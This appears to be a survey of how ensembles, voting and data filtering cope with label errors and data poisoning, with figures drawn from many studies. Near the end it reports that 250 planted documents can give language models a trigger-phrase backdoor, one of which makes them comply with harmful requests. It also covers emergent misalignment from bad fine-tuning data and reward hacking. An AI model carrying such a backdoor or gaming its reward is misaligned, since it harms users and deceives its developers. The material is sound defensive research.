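Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog", 8 for "frog" and 8 for "deer", and "cat" wins ties. "Cat" still wins the ordinary vote if any three models change their votes. In a second round between "cat" and "dog", 12 of the 16 models that voted for "frog" or "deer" prefer "cat", so "cat" wins by 32 to 18 and would still win that round if any seven models changed their votes.

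An attacker could also eliminate "cat" in the first round by raising two other classes above it. Seven changes could move six votes from "cat" to "frog" and one from "cat" to "dog", leaving 15 for "dog", 14 for "frog" and 13 for "cat". The run-off is therefore safe against only six changes, provided that "frog" and "deer" would do no better than "dog" against "cat" in a second round. This is still twice as many as before, without any extra training.

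Rezaei and colleagues also tested replacing each member with a group of networks that train on the same part from different random starting values. The system averages their scores. A poisoned sample still affects only one group, so the same proof applies. The table shows certified accuracy for five combinations, with 50 parts for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and 1,200 for MNIST.

| Method | Networks per part | CIFAR-10, 10 changes | CIFAR-10, 20 changes | Traffic signs, 15 changes | MNIST, 300 changes |
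|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 1 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 64.1% | 77.1% |
| Partition with run-off | 1 | 49.1% | 21.3% | 66.0% | 79.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 16 | 48.9% | 19.9% | 63.8% | 78.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 16 | 51.2% | 22.1% | 65.5% | 80.3% |
| Groups of networks with run-off | 16 | 52.7% | 27.5% | 70.6% | 81.8% |

In all four columns, the partition with a run-off scores higher than plain Finite Aggregation, which uses 16 times as many networks. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, the partition took about 3 hours to train on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation took 47 hours.

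With 32 networks in each group, up from 16, Rezaei and colleagues report much higher figures for CIFAR-10, including 47.6% against 20 changes, compared with 27.5% before. On the traffic signs, the same doubling added less than half a percentage point at any attack size. Averaging over more random starts normally brings diminishing returns, so the large CIFAR-10 gain needs confirmation before 47.6% is treated as the record.

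All these figures assume that the attacker can make the full number of allowed changes separately for each test image. A single poisoned dataset may not be able to change all the vulnerable predictions at once. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest number of predictions that one attack could change across a whole test set. For one altered sample, the difference is small. Wang and colleagues found that a 50-part ensemble on CIFAR-10 was certifiably right on 67.9% of test images when they considered each image separately, and on 68.8% when they considered the whole set.

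### How much poison any method could tolerate

These improvements are modest, possibly because there is a limit to what any defence can achieve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learning algorithm needs n clean samples to classify an input reliably, no defence that trains on N samples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. For a dataset of 50,000 samples, the limit would be on the order of 50 poisoned samples if the task needs 1,000 clean ones, and 500 if it needs only 100.

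If an attacker poisons about N/n of a dataset's N samples, a random draw of n samples would be expected to include at least one poisoned sample. The paper also gives a more precise argument, using two possible worlds that call for different answers on the same photograph. Turning data from one world into data from the other requires changing a share δ of the training samples. A learner therefore needs at least about 1/δ samples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker who changes δN samples can make them indistinguishable. If 1/δ samples are also enough for learning, then n, the number of samples needed to learn, is about 1/δ, and the attacker needs to change about N/n samples.

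Some tasks may need far more than 1/δ samples, so this argument does not prove the conjecture in general. Wang and colleagues proved it for some simplified problems. In one, the learner already knows how the inputs divide into k groups and only has to learn each group's label. It needs about k labelled samples, and an attacker can defeat any method by changing about 1/k of the dataset.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible design. A developer can make each part just large enough for its model to be reasonably accurate, which gives about N/n models and a radius proportional to that number. However, a constant factor of two or three would matter a great deal in practice.

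Using members that learn from less data would then improve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on automatically altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the members reached the same accuracy with half as many original images, so the data could be split into twice as many parts. The ensemble then tolerated about twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many.

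Doubling the tolerance is a larger gain than a run-off or Finite Aggregation achieved. The basic partition has a certified accuracy of 46.4% against 10 changes on CIFAR-10, so doubling its tolerance implies a similar accuracy against about 20 changes, where most methods in the table score 19% to 28%. Rezaei and colleagues did not use these altered copies, and combining them with their method might do better still.

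The conjecture concerns an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and wants to change the prediction for one particular input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because different test inputs may require different poisoned samples.

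### Stronger members and better assignment

Features learned from outside data also help train a good model on few samples. Jia and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from CIFAR-10 images, then trained each member on the features of only 100 images. Certified accuracy rose considerably. However, the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 samples and holds only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained network, which all the members share.

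Recent work also questions whether many parts are necessary. The basic proof assumes that changing one sample in a model's part is enough to change its vote, although many models would need far more poison than that. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand and combines the results. Suppose five models all vote "cat" on a two-class problem, and each would need 30 flipped labels to change its vote. An attacker must change three votes, which takes 90 flips, so the prediction is safe against 89. The basic proof guarantees safety against only two.

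When the ensemble's members were themselves robust, splitting the training data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. Some single models were also more robust than the ensemble guarantees suggested. The method applies to label flips and to very wide networks, for which the exact calculation is feasible. Levine and Feizi's 2020 label-flip figures may therefore no longer be the best available.

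Some data are harder to divide. In a graph, such as research papers linked by citations, an attacker can alter links as well as labels, and splitting the graph leaves each model with few of either. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses only about 10 parts when an attacker can alter both, and then guarantees almost nothing against even one altered label or link. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to language models.

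All the methods so far assign samples to members regardless of how suspicious the samples look. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Milan, tested whether it is better to send all the suspicious samples to one member and give up that member's vote. The researchers scored each sample by its distance from the boundary between the classes, from its neighbours and from the centre of each class.

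On Spambase, an email dataset, the simulated attacker relabelled 2% to 11% of the training data from spam to legitimate. Sending the riskiest samples to one member of the ensemble raised recall, the share of spam that the system caught, by an average of 0.020 compared with a single model. Assigning samples by hash raised it by 0.014, and spreading the risky samples evenly by 0.013. When at least 6% of the data were poisoned, the gain from sending the riskiest samples to one member was 0.047.

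The approach depends on accurate detection. One variant treated a sample as risky if any of the three scores looked unusual, and sent all those samples to one member. Its recall was 0.468 lower than a single model's, probably because the other members had too little data left. The researchers also set the detection thresholds separately for each type of attack, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack.

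Isolating the poisoned samples did not always improve recall, even when the researchers told the system exactly which samples were poisoned. On Spambase, isolation gave an average recall of 0.845, compared with 0.804 for a single model trained on everything and 0.874 for a single model trained after removing the poisoned samples. On Musk2, a small dataset of molecules, isolation gave a recall of 0.722, compared with 0.793 for a single model trained on the poisoned data. The poisoned molecules were concentrated in certain regions of the data, so isolating them left the other ensemble members with few examples from those regions.

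If samples are assigned to parts of the dataset by risk score, the proof that the ensemble tolerates a limited number of corrupted samples no longer applies. A sample's risk score depends on the rest of the dataset, so changing one sample can move others to different parts and affect the votes of many models.

### Few faults or many

The certificates depend on the number of altered samples, whatever the cause, so they cover accidental errors as well as attacks. But ordinary errors are usually far too numerous for the certificates to apply. Suppose 20% of the labels in a dataset of 50,000 images are wrong at random and a hash divides the images into 50 parts. There are 10,000 wrong labels, or about 200 among the 1,000 images in each part. The chance that a given part contains none is 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. The largest possible radius is 25 altered samples, far fewer than the 10,000 wrong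 labels.

Very few random errors would be enough to reach this point. Each error has a 49/50 chance of missing a given part, so 35 errors, an error rate of 0.07%, would leave only about half of the parts clean (0.98³⁵ = 0.49).

The ensemble may still classify most images correctly, because a model trained on 800 correct labels and 200 scattered wrong ones often predicts the right class. But partitioning doesn't help here, because each member's training data has the same fault rate as the full dataset and only a fiftieth of the examples to learn from.

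Partitioning the training data can reduce accuracy, as a rough comparison on CIFAR-10 shows. Chan and colleagues' ensemble of seven networks, each trained on all the images with 30% of the labels wrong, reached 79.9% accuracy. Levine and Feizi's 50-part ensemble reached 70.2% with no injected faults. The two studies used different network designs, but a developer who expects widespread random errors and no attack has little reason to partition the data.

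Widespread errors can also produce guarantees for wrong answers. If cats that resemble a particular photograph are often labeled "dog", 40 of the 50 models might classify that photograph as a dog and 10 as a cat. The prediction "dog" would then be guaranteed to withstand 14 or 15 further changes.

Levine and Feizi describe a case where a certificate does cover a very high rate of wrong labels. They divided the 13,007 MNIST training images of the digits 1 and 7 into two clusters by appearance, without using labels. They then treated each image as a separate part of the training set, and its label counted as one vote on which cluster was which digit. The system was right on 95.5% of test images, and all of those predictions were safe against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. This is close to the theoretical limit of 50% for two classes. Such a strong guarantee is possible only because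 the two digits look so different that the system hardly needs labels.

Partitioning is more useful when many faults come from one source. Suppose 50 contributors each supply 1,000 images and one of them mislabels everything. Assigning images by a hash of their pixels would put about 20 wrong labels in every part. If each contributor's images form a separate part, all 1,000 wrong labels affect a single vote. The proof still works, but its limit now applies to corrupt contributors instead of corrupt samples. A lead of 34 votes to 10 is safe even if 11 or 12 contributors, who supply almost a quarter of the data, are corrupt.

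Exact copies of an image have the same pixel sum, so the pixel-sum hash already sends a thousand copies of one poisoned image to only one model.

Grouping by source works only if an attacker cannot submit data under many names. It also makes the models differ more in what they learn. If a single contributor supplied all the photographs taken at night, only one of the 50 models would train on any of them, and the other 49 would outvote it.

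## Label errors in real datasets and what they do to ensembles

Researchers who inject faults must choose how many labels to corrupt and which ones. For *D-semble*, Chan and colleagues used fault rates from 10% to 50% and justified them with audits of real datasets, including two self-driving-car datasets with reported fault rates of 33% and 70%. However, not all of these audits measured the share of wrong labels.

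| Dataset | Reported rate | What the auditors checked | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (test set) | 0.54% | 275 suspicious labels out of 10,000 | Labels that reviewers did not confirm |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5.83% | 5,440 suspicious labels out of 50,000 | Labels that reviewers did not confirm |
| ChestX-ray14 | 20% | 100 X-rays | Wrong pneumonia labels |
| Udacity | 33% | 15,000 street images | Images with at least one fault |
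| Lyft Level 5 | 70% | 46 driving scenes | Scenes with at least one error |

The first two rates come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which audited ten image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The average error rate was 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of drawings. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the labels the software didn't flag. But some of the errors are debatable, because some images show two of the classes and the workers couldn't agree on others. In CIFAR-10, most workers agreed with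 the software's suggested replacement for only 18 of the 54 errors.

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from written reports. In *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021), three radiologists relabelled 100 X-rays drawn at random from a training sample of 2,000 and found that 20 were wrongly labelled for pneumonia. The label was wrong for four of the five X-rays marked "pneumonia" and for 16 of the other 95. Tang and colleagues warn that the 20% error rate may not apply to the whole dataset, because their sample had an unusually high share of pneumonia cases. The rate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

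In the two driving datasets, labellers had to draw a box around every vehicle and pedestrian. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision company, checked Udacity's 15,000 images by hand and found problems in 4,986, mostly missing boxes. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, found errors in 32 of 46 Lyft scenes, which are short recordings from a car's sensors. In both cases, a single missing box made the whole image or scene count as faulty. If every image contained ten objects and labellers missed 4% of all objects at random, about a third of the images would have a fault (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If every scene contained 100 objects, missing 1.2% of them at random would make about 70% of the scenes faulty.

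The driving datasets therefore don't justify mislabelling 30% or 50% of a classification dataset. Some classification datasets, however, have high error rates, especially when the labels come from the web. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives an error rate of 18.4% for 52,867 checked images in Food-101N, a set of food photographs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) list an estimate of 38% for Clothing1M, a set of a million images of clothes.

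### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

The software in the ten-dataset audit used confident learning, a method described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The method repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and applies it to the rest, until every example has predictions from a model that did not train on it. Otherwise, a model could memorise a wrong label during training and then predict that same label, so the error would be missed.

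The method then calculates a threshold for each class, the average probability that the model gives to that class for examples with that label. If an example reaches the threshold for a different class, its label is suspicious. An example that reaches more than one threshold counts towards the class with the highest probability. The table shows eight invented photographs.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Counted as |
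|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | Cat |
| 2 | Cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |
| 3 | Cat | 0.85 | 0.15 | Cat |
| 4 | Cat | 0.30 | 0.70 | Dog (suspicious) |
| 5 | Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Dog |
| 7 | Dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 8 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat (suspicious) |

The threshold is 0.75 for cats and 0.50 for dogs. Photographs 4 and 8 are suspicious. The model also rates photograph 7 as more likely to show a cat, but the probability of 0.60 is below the cat threshold, so the method does not count the photograph as either class. Separate thresholds are useful because models tend to be more confident about some classes than others.

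The counts also give an estimate of the total number of errors. One of the four photographs labelled "cat" counts as a dog. Of the four labelled "dog", three reached a threshold and one of those counts as a cat, which scales up to 1.33 out of four. The estimate is therefore 2.33 wrong labels out of eight. In their audit, Northcutt and colleagues flagged as many examples in each dataset as the estimated number of errors, starting with those where the predicted probability of another class most exceeded that of the labelled one.

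The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, and it needs reasonably accurate predictions. In the original paper, Northcutt and colleagues point out that label errors can't be separated from a model's own errors without some assumption about its predictions. In the ten-dataset audit, reviewers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as errors, but only 20% in CIFAR-10.

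### Label errors or a confused model

Chan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, to extract the noise transition matrix for *D-semble* from the CIFAR-10 training set. The wrong labels in that matrix total 3,528, or 7.1% of the 50,000 images. This is 13 times the error rate that the audit found in the test set, and more than the 5% that Chan and colleagues assume as an upper limit on the faults already in the data.

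The audit may have missed some errors, and the training labels could be worse than the test labels. But if reviewers found the same proportion of flagged labels to be wrong as in the test set, only about 690 of the 3,528 would be errors, or 1.4% of the training set. Most of the matrix would then reflect the model's errors on correctly labelled images.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) supports this interpretation. It uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, to check the test labels that confident learning flagged. For more than 30% of the flagged images, all the human annotators agreed with the original label. Chan and colleagues raised Cleanlab's confidence threshold and checked samples of flagged images by hand, which should have reduced false alarms, but the total is still hard to reconcile with the audit.

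The matrix can still be useful for fault injection, which uses only its pattern of confusions and scales the number of errors to the chosen rate. Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's labels for the same images, which suggests that models and people tend to confuse the same classes.

They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the errors were in several datasets. It is 0 if every possible confusion is equally common and close to 1 if a few confusions account for nearly all the errors. It was 0.6 for CIFAR-10, 0.9 for Food-101N and 0.95 for the traffic signs. The traffic-sign figure is high partly because there are 1,806 possible confusions among 43 classes, and a few hundred errors would leave most of them with no examples. Even if 1% of the labels were wrong completely at random, the coefficient would be about 0.8.

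### Three people label the same image

The human labels came from CIFAR-10N, for which Wei and colleagues paid crowdworkers to relabel all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and on average they were wrong 17.7% of the time. Wei and colleagues also created an "aggregate" set by majority vote, with 9.0% of labels wrong, and a "worst" set that uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, with 40.2% wrong.

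The errors were concentrated among similar classes. Workers often confused trucks with cars and one animal with another. Other confusions were rare and fairly evenly spread. Wei and colleagues also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, and 40.2% of those labels were wrong. Some of these errors are debatable. In photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label was usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

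The three workers form a small human ensemble, and their errors were correlated. A majority vote of their labels was wrong on 9.0% of the images. If they had made errors independently across the dataset, the vote would have been wrong on at most 8.3%, even if mistaken workers always chose the same wrong class. All three gave the same wrong label to about 240 images, whereas independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would have produced about three such cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant software predicts this correlation when some inputs are harder than others.

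### Same error rate, different images

Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended on the image as well as its class. They divided the images of each class into five groups by appearance and found that the pattern of errors varied between groups far more than chance would explain.

They then made an artificial copy of each label set with the same noise transition matrix, but with the wrong labels assigned to random images within each class. A network trained on the human "worst" labels reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the artificial copy. For the aggregate labels, the figures were 87.8% and 92.1%. Because the matrices were the same, the difference must come from which images had the wrong labels.

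Like the artificial copies, *D-semble*'s fault injection picks images at random within each class, so it probably understates how much harm human errors at the same rate would do to a single network. This experiment doesn't show how much of the extra harm a vote would correct.

Voting may not help when label errors are concentrated in a group of similar examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats and 200 of them are labelled "dog". If the errors are random, about 80% of the photographs in any large group of similar ones have the right label, and ensemble members that learn the most common label will recognise the cats. Now suppose all 200 wrong labels are among 250 blurred photographs. The noise transition matrix is the same, but 80% of the blurred photographs are labelled "dog", so members that learn the most common label will mistake those cats for dogs.

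Members that learn this pattern will all classify blurred cats as dogs, whatever their architecture or starting weights, and bagging would reproduce the pattern in most samples. Blur also hides the details that distinguish cats from dogs, so the members would be more likely to misclassify these photographs even with correct labels.

In the human labels for CIFAR-100, the most common label was wrong for some classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars. There were 500 images of streetcars, but workers used the streetcar label only about 200 times.

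More capable networks can be more likely to learn such errors. On the mislabelled test images in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks such as NASNet matched the original labels more often than smaller ones such as ResNet-18, but the corrected labels less often. The networks had not trained on these images, so they could not have memorised the labels and had probably learned the same systematic errors from the training set. Replacing an ensemble's members with stronger networks could therefore make these shared mistakes more common.

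### Pairs of networks that choose each other's data

An ordinary ensemble combines networks after training, but some methods for noisy labels have two networks interact during training. In co-teaching, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, which are likely to have correct labels, for the other to train on. A network that selected its own training examples could keep reinforcing its mistakes, but a partner with different starting weights may not share them.

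DivideMix extends this idea, as *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains. After brief ordinary training, DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high, and uses them to estimate the probability that each label is correct. It discards the labels that are probably wrong but keeps the images, and the networks generate new labels for them. It then trains on blends of two images. For example, a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

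The table shows the test accuracy that Wei and colleagues measured after training on human labels. Co-teaching+ is a later version of co-teaching, and ELR+ is another method that uses two networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 90.6% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% |
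| ELR+ | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix was nearly as accurate as ordinary training on the original labels (92.9%). Its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points lower with the human labels than with the artificial copy, compared with 9 points lower for ordinary training. Human errors that depend on the image are therefore not always harder to overcome than artificial ones. Groups in which most of the labels are wrong, like the blurred cats, must be fairly uncommon in CIFAR-10N.

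The results don't show how much the second network contributed. DivideMix and ELR+ also train on blended images, and Co-teaching+, which uses two networks without blending, gained much less. The comparison also omits an ordinary vote among separately trained networks. *ε-Softmax* (2025), which reprints some of the figures, describes them as accuracies from each method's best epoch. A developer without correctly labelled test data could not reliably identify that epoch.

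More recent papers report further gains on human labels. *SelectMix* (2025) reports the highest accuracy at the end of training among the methods it compares on CIFAR-10N, and a 2.5% lead on CIFAR-100N. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 84.3% on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% of labels wrong, which is 2.9% better than the next-best method. Several methods that did well on artificial errors did worse on this dataset, perhaps because their designers had tuned them to such errors. Clothing1M is another common test, but most of its images have no verified label, so researchers can't check which errors a method has corrected.

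Artificial errors can also be harder than human ones. Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 55.1% for DivideMix on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent errors, below the 71.1% it reached on human labels with the same error rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different networks and settings. The artificial errors may be harder because they went only to easily confused classes, while some of the human errors were more scattered. Newer methods do much better on the artificial errors, with ProMix reaching 76.2% and XMix 76.5%, although XMix also uses a network pretrained on other images.

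These methods can take a long time to train. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors, DivideMix took 4.8 times as long as a method that only selects which examples to train on. Cutting DivideMix's training time to about a fifth lowered its accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.7%.

### Using a vote to remove bad labels

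An ensemble can also filter out mislabeled examples before the final model is trained. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, had several classifiers predict the labels of examples they had not trained on, as Smith and Martinez later did. A majority filter removes an example if more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

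A filter can make two kinds of error, removing a correctly labelled example or keeping a mislabelled one. Suppose that there are three classifiers, each of which disagrees with 20% of the correct labels and agrees with 20% of the wrong ones, and that their errors are independent. A majority filter makes each kind of error with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

A consensus filter removes a correctly labelled example 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but keeps a mislabelled one 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The table applies these rates to a dataset of 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them mislabelled.

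| Filter | Correct examples removed | Wrong labels kept | Wrong labels in the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1,800 | 200 | 2.7% |
| Majority of three | 936 | 104 | 1.3% |
| Consensus of three | 72 | 488 | 5.2% |

Brodley and Friedl recommend consensus filters when data are scarce and majority filters when data are plentiful. On five datasets, filtering significantly improved accuracy with up to 30% of the labels wrong. It also worked better than training an ensemble on the unfiltered data and taking a majority vote, which gave only some protection. If an ensemble's members can outvote wrong labels, it may therefore be better to use them to clean the data first.

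However, the calculation assumes independent errors. In the blurred-cat example, either filter would keep the 200 wrong labels, and a majority filter could also remove many of the 50 correct ones.

Filters can also discard rare but correctly labelled examples, because these don't fit the patterns that the classifiers have learned. A consensus filter protects them better, since it keeps an example if at least one classifier agrees with its label. Confident learning makes similar mistakes. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, it flagged an aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, although both labels were correct. Deleting all the flagged images from the CIFAR-10 test set would have removed 221 with acceptable labels and only 54 with errors.

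Mislabelled training examples can still be useful. Tang and colleagues estimated how much each X-ray contributed to the accuracy of a pneumonia classifier. Of the 100 least valuable X-rays, 65 had wrong labels, and removing low-value X-rays improved accuracy. But 22 of the 100 most valuable X-rays were wrongly labelled "pneumonia" and showed other abnormalities or signs that can indicate pneumonia. Real pneumonia cases were rare in the training data, so these X-rays probably helped the classifier recognise diseased lungs.

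Filters that compare labels with predictions can't find an object that nobody labelled. Kang and colleagues instead looked for objects that a detector picked up consistently from one moment to the next but no human had labelled. In one 15-second scene, they found 18 of the 24 objects that labellers had missed. They also found a motorcycle that was near the car and visible for less than a second, which the labellers and an earlier internal audit had missed.

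## Language models and reward models

Language models learn in stages, and the training data for each stage can contain faults. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in far more text than anyone could check, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of example answers. Many developers then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during further training.

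### A few hundred poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the standard runs, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt.

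The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up only 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest models.

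The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and the other made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

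With accidental mislabelling, by contrast, the share of wrong labels matters because the correct labels of similar examples counteract them. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to change how a model responds to the phrase.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors and did not check whether these survive the fine-tuning that developers normally do before releasing a model. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

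They did not test ensembles either, but they trained each configuration three times from different random starting weights. With 250 poisoned documents, all three runs acquired the backdoor at every model size. A vote among the three models would therefore fail whenever the trigger appeared.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

Fine-tuned language models can tolerate a fair number of scattered errors in their training data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the small models were right 79.2% of the time, so about a fifth of their labels were probably wrong. The large models' accuracy rose from 75.1% before this training to 82.5% after it, higher than that of the small models. With correct labels, it would have reached 86.3%. The training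 method relied partly on the large models' confidence, which makes them less likely to adopt labels that contradict their confident predictions.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field.

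The paper's abstract and conclusion describe severe harm when 10% to 25% of the answers are wrong, but its results section calls the effect of that share insignificant. That section reports that performance in finance, health and law rose sharply as the share of correct answers went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. This suggests that serious damage occurred only when most of the answers were wrong.

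The comparison with clean data is also weak. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, as the case with 100% correct answers, so harm from the fine-tuning itself would look like harm from wrong answers. Two of the three authors work for a data company, which has a commercial interest in the paper's advice to curate data carefully.

If language models do tolerate wrong training answers better than image networks, a plausible explanation is that GPT-4o answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and saw each wrong answer only once during training. An image network trained from scratch on wrong labels has no earlier knowledge, and it usually has many epochs in which to memorise the errors.

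Wrong answers in training data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data never mention, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. Good advice in the same field did not have this effect. The degree of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers, and subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. When a model had been misaligned by training on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment.

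Ouyang and colleagues saw noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers about code had no such effect in their experiments, although earlier researchers had produced emergent misalignment with insecure code.

Models also differ in how susceptible they are. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, with larger models generally more affected. The models mastered the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping more than 90% of task performance. Similarly, the networks trained on digits learned to recognise them before memorising wrong labels. Comparisons of susceptibility between models require caution, however. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that, across eight models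 and 13 datasets, the measured rate of misalignment depended on the model, the data and the training setup, and that two models with the same rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

These studies examined single models, so any conclusion about voting extrapolates from them. Copies of a susceptible model trained on the same bad advice would probably change in the same direction, as image networks do when wrong labels form a pattern. An ensemble of different models might do better, because most of the twelve open models did not become consistently misaligned.

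### Wrong preferences

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 75% probability. Training raises the score of the answer the annotator chose and lowers the score of the other.

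Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites typical agreement rates of 60% to 75%. If each of two annotators independently picks the worse answer with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). An agreement rate of 75% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, and one of 60% to about 28%, both lower than the disagreement rates of 25% and 40%. Some disagreements also reflect differences in taste, where neither annotator is wrong.

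Random errors at these rates are well below the 50% limit for two classes, so they should leave most rankings intact. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, where a reward model has to recognise the better answer, accuracy was 84.3% after training on the original labels, 75.7% when half of the labels were random and 53.2% when all of them were. A random label is right about half of the time, so when half of the labels were random, roughly a quarter of all labels were wrong.

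*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a milder form of noise, in which a label is more likely to be wrong when the two answers are nearly equal in quality. Although 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, the results followed the same scaling curve as with perfect labels, though slightly less closely. Mistakes about near-ties do little harm because either answer would have been acceptable.

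Real errors are less evenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds wrong preferences in public datasets regardless of the source of the annotations, and argues that they are most common for complex or ambiguous prompts. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional support and prefer a comforting answer to a better one. A group of such errors resembles the blurred cats mostly labelled "dog". Reward models that learn from the same faulty labels will all favour comforting answers in general.

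### Five reward models instead of one

A reward model's errors matter more than its benchmark accuracy suggests, because the language model is trained to get high scores from it. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the language model will produce more answers of that kind. This is called reward hacking. Scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stops improving or gets worse.

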